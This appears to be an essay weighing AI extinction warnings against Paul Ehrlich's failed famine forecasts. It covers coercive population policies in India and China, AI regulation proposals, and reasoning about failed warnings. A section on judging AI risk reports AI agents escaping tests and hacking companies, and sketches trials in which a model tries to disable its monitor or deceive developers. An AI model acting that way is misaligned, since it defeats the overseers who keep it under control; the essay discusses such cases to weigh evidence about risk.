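| 1943 | The Rockefeller Foundation starts a crop programme in Mexico, which Borlaug joins the next year |
| 1952 | India adopts a national family planning programme |
| 1959 | A Ford Foundation team warns that India could be 28 million tons of grain short by 1965–66 |
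| 1960 | The two foundations set up a rice research institute in the Philippines |
| 1966 | India imports 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed, and the rice institute releases its first high-yield variety |
| 1967 | The US Congress sets aside $35 million for family planning abroad |
| March 1968 | William Gaud, an American aid official, coins the term "Green Revolution" |
| May 1968 | *The Population Bomb* appears |

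Farmers were already harvesting the new wheat when Ehrlich's book came out. He could not have caused decisions that other people had made two to twenty-five years earlier. He had also ruled out rescue by any crash programme, so a successful one would have proved his forecast wrong even if he had inspired it.

Earlier warnings have a much better claim to have helped prevent famine. The Ford Foundation's report was itself a Malthusian forecast for a specific date, and India responded by concentrating fertiliser, seed and credit in its most promising districts. The US government supported crop research and pressed India to invest more in farming, partly because it feared that hunger would help communism spread. When the monsoon failed in 1965, India ran badly short of grain. People observed the danger and acted on the warning, but it is harder to say what would have happened without it, since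 India might have bought the Mexican seed after its bad harvests anyway.

This counts against the simplest argument from the record of failed forecasts. Critics who list a century of failed Malthusian forecasts should acknowledge that some of those forecasts helped secure funding for the research that made later ones fail. But the credit belongs to people who both warned of a shortage and proposed a way to grow more food.

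Ehrlich may have had more influence on births. Population growth was already slowing, but governments spent more on family planning in the years after his book came out. There is good evidence that such programmes can reduce births. In Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, health workers began taking contraceptives from door to door in about half the villages in 1977. Within five years, fertility in those villages was about 15 percent lower than in the others. But this does not show how much of the governments' spending was due to Ehrlich.

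### How anyone could tell with AI

If AI has caused no mass deaths by 2050, one side will say the danger was imaginary and the other will say people prevented a disaster. Determining which side is right may depend on records that companies and governments keep now.

Records of near misses would be useful. AI agents have already escaped from tests and hacked other companies, but those break-ins were far from causing human extinction. In a convincing near miss, an AI would have the means and a plan to do enormous harm, and would fail only because a particular safeguard stopped it. Investigators would need the logs to check each of these points. Without them, whether people called an incident a bug or an attempted takeover could depend on how optimistic they already were about AI.

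The reasons for each response matter too. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the immediate cause was an accident, not a forecast of extinction. Earlier warnings may still deserve some credit if they led the company to have people ready to recognise what had happened. Companies could settle such questions by recording what they were worried about, and who raised it, when they add a safeguard or delay a model.

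Tests in which developers find and correct dangerous behaviour could help show whether a safety measure was needed. Suppose researchers train two copies of a model, identical except that one gets a new safety treatment, and run each through 1,000 trials in a sealed system. If the untreated copy tries to disable its monitor in 60 trials and the treated copy in none, the treatment prevented those attempts. If neither copy tries, the treatment was unnecessary, at least for that behaviour. The experiments on o3 are a step towards such a comparison, though models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

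People already use AI systems with few or no safeguards. Anyone can download some capable models and remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. If these models do little damage over several years, that will be evidence that safeguards on equally capable models were not preventing a catastrophe. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one with Italy in 2000. The unguarded models may be less capable than the best ones, and the systems they are used to attack may be safe only because other people had already used AI to repair the software.

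Such evidence could show that people had averted a serious AI disaster. Showing that they had averted extinction would be much harder, because there is no unprotected Earth to compare with ours. Ozone scientists overcame the same difficulty with models, but they knew the chemistry and could check the models against satellite measurements. No model of how AI, companies and governments interact has passed a comparable check.

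Those who warn about AI could still make their claims easier to judge by committing to predictions in advance. A researcher might predict how often a particular model will try to deceive its developers if they skip a particular treatment, then let someone else test the model without it. If the model never tried to deceive them, the researcher could not credit the treatment, because the model had not received it.

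## Forced sterilisation and the cost of acting on a wrong warning

Companies probably wasted some of the money they spent on the year 2000 bug. The fear of overpopulation did much worse damage, because governments in India and China used force to stop people from having children. Critics of the AI warnings think drastic measures against AI could also hurt people needlessly.

### India's sterilisation drive

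In a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, Ehrlich backed a plan to forcibly sterilise every Indian man with three or more children. He thought the United States should have offered helicopters, surgical instruments, and doctors to train people to perform vasectomies. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," he wrote. He compared population growth to a cancer and said that cutting it out would demand "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions".

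The plan came from India, where Sripati Chandrasekhar, the minister responsible for family planning, proposed it in 1967. According to the Association for Asian Studies, the demographer R. A. Gopalswami had already recommended mass sterilisation in the early 1950s, arguing that it needed only minor surgery and no follow-up.

American pressure also came before Ehrlich's book. In 1965, when famine threatened India, President Lyndon Johnson refused to send food until the Indian government agreed to offer incentives for sterilisation. The Association for Asian Studies takes this from Matthew Connelly, a historian of the population control movement. Astral Codex Ten lists Johnson among Ehrlich's supporters, but he set this condition three years before *The Population Bomb* appeared and left office eight months after.

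The worst abuses began in June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency after a court ruled that she had broken election law. She jailed thousands of opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, made sterilisation central to his political programme and gave every state a quota.

Officials had tried most of the methods before the Emergency. In 1971 the state of Kerala set up vasectomy camps and paid volunteers almost a month's salary. During the Emergency, officials elsewhere replaced such rewards with penalties. Teachers and police officers lost pay if they recruited too few people for sterilisation. Workers needed a sterilisation certificate to collect their salaries, drivers needed one to renew a licence, and hospitals suspended free treatment for people without one. Police seized poor men at railway stations, married or not.

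In Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, operations at the camps rose from 331 a day to 5,664. Some villagers hid in their fields for days. When others fought back, police shot dead 13 people in one village and 25 in the town of Muzaffarnagar. Patients also died of infections after hurried operations, but the government released no count during the Emergency.

The number of sterilisations rose from 1.3 million in 1974–75 to 2.6 million in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay gives a total of about eight million over two years, which is too low because the last two figures add up to 10.7 million. Nobody knows how many of the people sterilised freely agreed, but Alexander thinks it was probably well below half.

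Gandhi called an election in early 1977 and lost. Her party did badly in the northern states where officials had used the most force, and gained votes in Kerala and Tamil Nadu, where they had used less. Sterilisations then fell by about 90 percent. The drive could not have prevented a famine in the 1970s anyway, because it could only reduce future births, not the number of people who already needed food.

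### How much Ehrlich was to blame

Danny Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the Indian programme. Alexander goes further, saying that Ehrlich's ideas "led to" several million forced sterilisations. Historians point to older and broader causes. The Indian History Collective summarises Connelly's finding that efforts to limit family size in India began decades before the Emergency, as part of a global project. The World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilisation between 1972 and 1980. Williams concluded in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, using records from the official inquiry into the Emergency, that the government wanted a technical fix for poverty.

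Sanjay Gandhi's ambition mattered too. The Association for Asian Studies argues that he wanted a large national problem he could seem to solve quickly, and that the sterilisation drive made more sense as politics than as population policy. *Birth Control*, the New York Sun's review of Connelly's book, also gives him a crucial role.

Ehrlich deserves blame for recommending coercion and making it more respectable among Western readers. But there is no good evidence that the drive depended on him. The belief that population growth was an emergency did contribute, and many officials and foundations held it before he became famous.

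### China and the Club of Rome

Historians have traced a coercive policy in China more directly to a published warning, the Club of Rome's 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*.

Song Jian was a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in the control of machines. In 1978 he attended an engineering congress in Helsinki, where the Club of Rome's ideas were popular, according to The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*. He then applied similar modelling to China's population. Law & Liberty reports that he built his model around assumptions from alarmist Western books, and that its "optimal solution" was to reduce births to one child per woman immediately. He apparently did not know that many Western scientists disputed the Club's findings.

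The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) found that the core ideas of the one-child policy came from Western science, particularly the Club of Rome's work. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she writes that Song modified that work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. Song had a powerful patron, Mao Zedong's science adviser Qian Xuesen, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). The leaders were also eager to show that they now relied on science.

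The MIT team had not recommended anything like this. The gentler of its stable scenarios assumed that birth control was perfect and that couples wanted two children. Ridley reasonably complains that the Club of Rome has never acknowledged its part in the policy, but Song and the Chinese government bear much more of the responsibility.

Ehrlich's part is harder to establish. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point*, written after he died, says he inspired the one-child policy, which it blames for an estimated 20 million "missing girls". Law & Liberty says Song drew on *The Population Bomb* as well as *The Limits to Growth*, but Greenhalgh names only the Club of Rome in her summaries of her findings.

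China was also coercing people before Song built his model. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes a 1970s campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which made couples marry later, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed women with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Doctors inserted 6.17 million intrauterine devices in 1971 and 13.95 million in 1973.

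Up to three-quarters of the fall in Chinese fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began in 1980. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the later fall to economic development and reject the claim that the policy prevented 400 million births. Song's model therefore helped to tighten an already coercive system, causing great suffering and having much less effect on the population than the government said.

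### What people propose to do about AI

Critics such as McKenzie fear that a halt to AI research would repeat this history. Someone who is sure everyone will die can justify almost any measure to prevent it, and if the forecast is wrong, the measure does harm without preventing any deaths. Some people who fear AI share this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them".

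Amodei's own proposals are fairly mild. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law with five parts, which *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) also describes. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model (one of the most capable) when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and the government could block its training or release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

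To stop AI from improving itself too quickly, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

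Others want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some research. People could keep using existing AI systems. In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

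| Proposal | What it would restrict | Main costs if AI was never dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing and evaluators inside companies | Models that pose an unacceptable risk | Weeks or months of delay; officials may block harmless products |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | AI research done by AI | Slower progress |
| An enforced international halt | Large training runs and some research, everywhere | Years of delay to medicine and growth; surveillance of chips and researchers; possible armed conflict |

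Delaying AI could lead to deaths that it might have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Controls also give whoever enforces them power over the technology. Amodei wants a clear legal process for blocking models, so that officials cannot make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". An international halt would need a much more powerful authority, and a country that suspected a rival of cheating might attack that rival.

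Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He runs one of these companies, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Restricting a product is very different from operating on someone by force. If a regulator blocks a model, the company loses sales and its customers have to use an older model. Governments already restrict new drugs in this way, and few people regard drug testing as an atrocity. This difference is a strong defence of Amodei's proposals, but a weaker defence of an enforced halt, which could put researchers in prison and kill people near a bombed data centre.

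Another reply is that failing to restrict an AI that kills everyone would be a much worse mistake than restricting AI needlessly. Governments can lift needless restrictions later, although this would not bring back patients who died in the meantime. Nobody will be left to correct the mistake if an AI kills everyone.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 66 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would cost about 6.6 million lives. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion. On present lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

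6.6 million / 8.3 billion = 0.0008

or about 1 in 1,250. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by about 1 in 125. These figures leave out economic losses, the risk of war and future generations. They also say nothing about whether a delay would reduce the danger at all. It might increase it if less careful developers used the time to catch up.

Ehrlich made a similar argument in the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, where he compared his advice to Pascal's wager, the case that it is prudent to believe in God because a mistaken believer loses little. If he was wrong about overpopulation, he wrote, people would still be better fed and happier for having acted. He left out the people whom governments would sterilise by force on his recommendation. The difference between the two errors is a good argument for caution only if the people making it honestly count the harm the precautions will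 do.

### A defence of Ehrlich

*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* is mostly a dialogue about whether forced sterilisation has discredited eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity. One character, Beroe, answers that environmentalists supported far more forced sterilisations than eugenicists did, yet people still accept most environmental ideas. Beroe thinks past atrocities should make people wary of similar actions but should rarely stop anyone from discussing an idea, and Alexander says he agrees. By the same reasoning, India's history of forced sterilisation is a good argument against coercive measures, but it does little to justify silencing someone who thinks AI is dangerous.

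In the last footnote, a character called Coria claims that "in expectation, Paul Ehrlich did nothing wrong". Coria says Ehrlich had good reason to believe that a population explosion would end the world, and that if he had been right, mass sterilisation would have been the only way to save it. He also took his case to governments, which Coria thinks is what people should do when they believe an emergency justifies breaking the normal rules. His advice turned out badly, but Coria calls him "stupid but not evil", like someone who hugs a friend without knowing that the hug will burst a blood vessel.

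Beroe objects that this could justify anything. Alexander says he does "definitely not" agree with Coria's conclusion, but the problem bothers him. Governments override people's rights in emergencies, as they did with lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he finds it hard to allow that without accepting much of what Coria says.

Coria's case fails partly on the facts. The new high-yield grain offered another remedy, as Ehrlich knew. India also adopted forced sterilisation without a fair public debate, because Indira Gandhi had locked up her opponents and censored the newspapers. Voters removed her at the first opportunity. By Coria's own standard, the government should at least have let people argue against the policy before using the police to enforce it.

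### Jones's calculations

The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much extinction risk is worth accepting in return for AI's benefits. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises living standards by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries some chance that everyone dies. From the values that American regulators put on preventing a death, Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is therefore worthwhile as long as

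6 × the yearly chance of extinction ≤ 10 percent

In Jones's example, if the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the cost is 6 percent and society should carry on. If the chance is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should stop at once. The answer changes at about 1.7 percent, and Jones says the two risks are "completely made up".

Even at 1 percent, when society should stop using the AI depends on how much people value extra wealth once they are rich. Under one common assumption, society should use it for 40 years. People would be 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone would die. If the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer, society should stop after four and a half years, for a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

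Better medicine raises the acceptable risk. Jones's fuller model treats adopting AI as a single gamble. Under the more cautious assumption about wealth, a risk of up to 4.9 percent is acceptable for growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the limit rises to 29 percent. This is a serious argument against giving up AI permanently, but a much weaker one against a short delay, which would only postpone the longer lives. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered.

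Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much society should spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. He assumes that the risk occurs once, after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part.

In his main example, the risk is 1 percent. The life that an average person would have left after ten years is worth about 120 times a year's consumption, so the removable half of the risk costs

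0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6 years of consumption

To test whether the first dollar of safety spending is worthwhile, Jones multiplies this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and by the ten years available. The result is 3, and anything above 1 means society should spend something. If the risk were only 0.1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

| Chance of extinction without spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of national income |
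|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Survey forecasts fall on both sides of this line. The superforecasters' median was a 0.4 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 percent per decade, and at that level the best spending in Jones's main example would be zero. The AI researchers' median was 5 percent, but it had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction. If a fifth of it were extinction risk in the next decade, the best spending would be 15.8 percent.

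Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. In about a third of them the best choice was to spend nothing, but the average optimal spending was 8.1 percent of national income. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion with another model, in which society would give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to remove a risk of about 1 percent. Both results depend on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

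Jones's calculation counts only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises the optimal level of spending in his main example from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. If all possible future people count, the stakes become so large that almost any sacrifice can seem justified. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

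But ordinary cost-benefit analysis might not have stopped Ehrlich. He was nearly certain of mass famine, and anyone who put his probability into a formula like Jones's would have concluded that an enormous effort was justified. The formula also measures costs in money, so it would not have counted the violation of a man dragged from a railway station to a vasectomy camp.

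## How much a record of failed warnings proves

Ehrlich's near certainty would have distorted any calculation, so it matters how much trust a new warning deserves before anyone examines its details. Many critics would give the AI warnings very little trust. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) wrote that humans are "terrible at foresight", especially about apocalypses. One of his examples is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who told *Playboy* in 1963 that the threat of nuclear war made the odds "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century.

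Russell's odds amount to a 75 percent chance of extinction. Someone who at first thought Russell and a sceptic who saw no danger were equally likely to be right should have given Russell only a 20 percent chance once humanity had survived to the year 2000.

Bailey argues from the record of failed warnings. This argument works only if the past cases are a fair sample and are similar to the new one.

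### What one example shows

In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander discussed a version of the argument which held that warnings about AI must be wrong because people had once wrongly warned that coffee would do great harm. He replied that one could just as well argue that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

Alexander considered that the critics might only be trying to remind readers how common false alarms are. But people also ignored good warnings about tobacco, lead in petrol, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone who argues from false alarms has to show that they are more common than ignored good warnings, and Alexander doubted that anybody had.

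He found the same fault in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. The example shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but hardly anyone denies that.

How a person found an example matters more than the example itself. Suppose a jar holds 100 slips of paper, each describing an old warning. On one theory, 90 of the warnings were false alarms, and on another, only 30 were. If a critic draws a slip blindly and it is a false alarm, that favours the first theory by three to one. If the critic reads all the slips and picks out a false alarm, that favours neither theory, because the critic could have found one under either. Bailey and other critics give several examples, but a hand-picked list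 of ten false alarms shows only that at least ten of the warnings were false.

Alexander's list of ignored warnings was selective too. In October 2025 another blogger argued that even the warnings people now laugh at had often come true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. Readers objected that the blogger's list was also selective. The fear that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to Satanism, for example, did not come true. They added that warnings of social decline differ in kind from warnings of the apocalypse.

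Both objections are right, but the blogger had noticed a real problem with tallying failed warnings. A weaver who said that machines would take his job made an accurate forecast, even if his great-grandchildren are glad of cheap clothes. Critics who count his warning as a false alarm are judging his values rather than whether his prediction came true.

### Which warnings to count

A fair choice of examples still leaves the question of what they should be examples of. If the reference class is every claim that the world is about to end, the record is dismal. Lists of failed dates have well over a hundred entries. A simple rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating a chance from a short record, is

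(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

After 150 failed forecasts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 152 chance of being right, or about 0.7 percent. But most of those forecasts came from scripture, visions or the positions of the planets, so their failure provides hardly any evidence about computer science. For example, a group of London astrologers predicted that a flood would begin the end of the world on 1 February 1524, and 20,000 people are said to have left their homes for higher ground.

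In a section of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo counts only scares that many relevant experts supported. Working from memory, he lists four: a Malthusian crisis, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He considers the first false and the other three real dangers that people have averted, at least so far. Even if all four count as failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 6, about 25 times the figure from the longer list. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the danger from AI, and they differ only because the lists include different cases.

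Petillo's own examples don't support his conclusion that a doomsday scenario backed by leading experts usually describes a real threat to human existence. Molina and Rowland warned of skin cancer, not extinction, and most climate scientists don't expect extinction either. Only nuclear war comes close to being such a threat, and many experts think it would leave survivors.

Mass death is far more common than extinction. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's people within a decade, which implies about a 2 percent chance of such an event each year. For events that killed at least 10 percent, the yearly chance is about 0.2 percent. Over a decade, the chance of at least one event is about 18 percent at the lower threshold and 2 percent at the higher. The famine Ehrlich forecast would have killed at least 6 percent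 of humanity, which falls between the two thresholds. Forecasting a famine of that size was not absurd, but this history could not justify near certainty.

That count covers disasters rather than warnings, and people foresaw few of those disasters long in advance. Critics are right that experts often predict disasters that never happen, but experts also often fail to predict real ones, which is a reason to distrust their reassurances too.

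The same warning can count as a success in one class of forecasts and a failure in another. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, according to an estimate in Palladium. Baldwin was right to expect mass death and the bombing of cities, but European civilisation survived.

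Too few warnings have come from a technology's own builders to estimate how often such warnings fail, though they might seem the closest match to AI. In 1950 Szilard, who had helped develop the atomic bomb, described "cobalt bombs" that could cover the Earth in lethal fallout. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to kill everyone. Thomas Edison warned that alternating current was deadly while he was selling direct current, but electric wires were killing people in New York. In 1974 leading geneticists asked their colleagues to pause some gene-splicing experiments, and the outbreaks they feared never came.

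Other reference classes make AI look much more dangerous. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) includes the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. It combines several classes with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Freitas Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme value. The weights are partly intuitive, so someone with different intuitions would get a different answer.

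The sceptical paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no reference class fits AI extinction, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies the way a car insurer does. This is a good objection both to people who base an estimate on the extinction of the mammoths and to critics who infer a probability near zero from failed famine forecasts.

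### A count of alleged false alarms

The most careful count of failed warnings covers health and the environment. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for cases in which governments had supposedly acted on a danger that did not exist. They found 88, mostly in books and articles by critics of regulation, and checked each against later scientific reviews. An earlier version appeared in a risk journal as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

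| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Governments never acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Hair dyes |
| Removing the danger would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Clear false alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu |

Critics had called all 88 of these warnings false alarms, but nearly a third of the dangers were real. The critics' lists included acid rain and the ozone layer. This is a good reason to check any list of failed warnings before relying on it.

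The low number of clear false alarms is less impressive because it depends heavily on Hansen and Tickner's definition. A case counted only if a government had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" that there was no danger. Large studies refuted the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. By this definition, 4 of the 88 cases were false alarms, or about 5 percent. Counting as false every alarm that governments ignored, and comparing them only with the real dangers, would give 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. Some verdicts are also debatable. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real danger, and many food scientists would disagree.

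The chapter appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which mostly describes good warnings that people ignored, such as those about lead in petrol. For the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. A collection like this has the opposite bias from Bailey's list.

The swine flu case shows how an unbroken record can mislead. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. Every earlier new strain that health officials knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, which led to some deaths, but the epidemic never came. Like Bailey, the officials had reasoned from past cases, but they concluded that there was cause for alarm.

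A fairer count would collect the warnings before checking how they turned out. Researchers could go through every issue of *Science* and *Nature* from 1950 to 1990 and record each warning of mass death, with its deadline, its conditions and how sure its author was. Other people would then judge the outcomes, with a separate verdict for dangers that people had averted. The count would have to include each repeated forecast only once, or Ehrlich alone would take up a good part of the list. Researchers would also need a list of the disasters that nobody warned about. This would be a lot of work, and nobody seems to have done it.

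### Why nobody could have recorded a success

No count of past warnings can include an extinction warning that came true, because nobody would be left to do the counting. This bias is called an observer selection effect. Survivors will find that every extinction warning so far has failed, whether the dangers were imaginary or the survivors were lucky.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can exist only on planets that have escaped them. To avoid this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. From Earth's fairly late formation, they calculate that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in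 a billion years.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends the argument to prophets. Only people who are still alive can notice that a doomsday preacher was wrong, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

Humanity's survival so far is evidence about the risk of extinction, for reasons Thomas (2024) sets out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In one of Thomas's examples, a man seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet, because he went looking for people who were alive. If he had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is informative in the same way.

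His main example is a supervolcano. Suppose there is a chance P of an eruption in each generation, and a chance Q that life survives each eruption. People look back over n generations and find k eruptions. The probability of that history is

(number of possible orders) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor, Q^k, measures how lucky the survivors were. It is the same for every value of P, so it does not affect the estimate of P. If there were 5 eruptions in 100 generations, the best estimate of P is 5 percent, however deadly eruptions are. Survivors tend to have seen fewer eruptions than average, but people are also more likely to survive where eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out. A reader of *Don't Be Comforted* who signed as Toby had made the same point with coin tosses and a painted tile, and the post's author had no convincing answer.

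Humanity's survival is some evidence of safety, but only from dangers that already existed. People can learn something about the danger of nuclear weapons from having lived with them for eight decades. No AI has yet been able to kill everyone, so survival so far is very weak evidence about what would happen if one could.

*Memetic Judo #1* borrows an idea from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, who compares technologies by their "blast radius". An explosion at a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. As the radius grows, a long record of survivable accidents becomes a poorer guide to the next one.

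Observer selection is an excuse only for failed warnings of extinction, since nobody would be left to record that such a warning came true. Many people would have survived the famine Ehrlich predicted and could have confirmed it, and survivors of the war Baldwin warned of saw that European civilisation had not ended. Survivors can also count near misses. If asteroids large enough to kill everyone struck often, slightly smaller ones would strike even more often and leave craters. Likewise, someone who predicts that AI will kill thousands of people by 2028 will be wrong if nobody dies.

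### Why doom stories spread

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium makes the best case that people would believe in a technological apocalypse whether or not one was coming. He notes that popular fear of one began abruptly after the First World War, not with the Industrial Revolution. The war had destroyed many people's faith in steady progress. In the 1860s some British intellectuals had worried that coal would run out and industry would end with it, but the public took little notice.

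He describes how each scare then develops. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some vividly describe how this could happen within a decade or two, and the careful ones state their assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists pass the story on without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the story.

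The AI warnings fit much of this. The *AI 2027* forecasters had to add a note explaining that they were not sure of 2027, and a newspaper headline attached Coxon's date to Hubinger's 10 percent. There is also plenty of demand for predictions of doom. In a 2012 poll across 20 countries, about one person in seven expected the world to end in their lifetime, long before most of them had heard of superintelligence.

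Landau-Taylor's most damaging observation is that people keep predicting catastrophe but change their reasons. They first thought that nuclear explosions would end civilisation, then that fallout would, and in the 1980s that soot would block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". When believers replace each failed mechanism with a new one, the mechanism may not be why they expect catastrophe. But scientists also change their explanations when they learn more, and soot from burning cities was a new hypothesis that researchers could test. Landau-Taylor cites evidence against it from oil fires and wildfires, which is a better argument than questioning the motives of the people who proposed it.

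His theory also doesn't easily explain why some scares failed to spread. If the public wants apocalypses so badly, engineered pandemics and self-copying nanomachines should have been very popular fears. He answers that they fit less well with the idea of industry destroying itself through pride, and that the best activists chose other causes. That may be true, but his theory is hard to test if it can explain both the scares that spread and the ones that didn't.

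A belief can be true even when people have a motive to hold it. In the 1930s people had strong emotional reasons to expect another terrible war, and World War II followed. If Landau-Taylor is right, the popularity of a doom story is poor evidence that it is true. This does not affect the experiments on o3, because their results do not depend on whether people find such stories appealing.

People also have motives for complacency. According to Hansen and Tickner, some companies have recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on evidence that their products were dangerous. Assessors with a stake in a technology tend to underestimate its risks, partly because they assume that hazards they have not identified pose no risk. Officials may be slow to admit a problem because the public will then expect them to solve it. AI companies and their investors have a lot of money at stake, and people in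 general prefer not to think about dying. Alexander replied to arguments from bias that working out which bias to correct for is as hard as answering the original question.

### Where to start and what to ask for

Vivid warnings with impressive supporters have failed often enough that a new one should start with a low probability, which evidence can then raise. Suppose a reader finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if AI is on course to kill everyone as if it is not. Someone who started at 10 percent should move to 69 percent, and someone who started at 1 percent should move to 17 percent. The starting point matters a lot, but neither reader can ignore the evidence.

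Landau-Taylor's advice is to "hold out for a full argument" that covers every step. That is fair to ask of anyone who claims that extinction is nearly certain, since one weak step makes such confidence unreasonable. For AI, it means asking for evidence that training produces lasting goals and that a system could reach every survivor, as well as evidence that AI is improving quickly. But a full argument would be too much to require before taking any precaution, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol without one.
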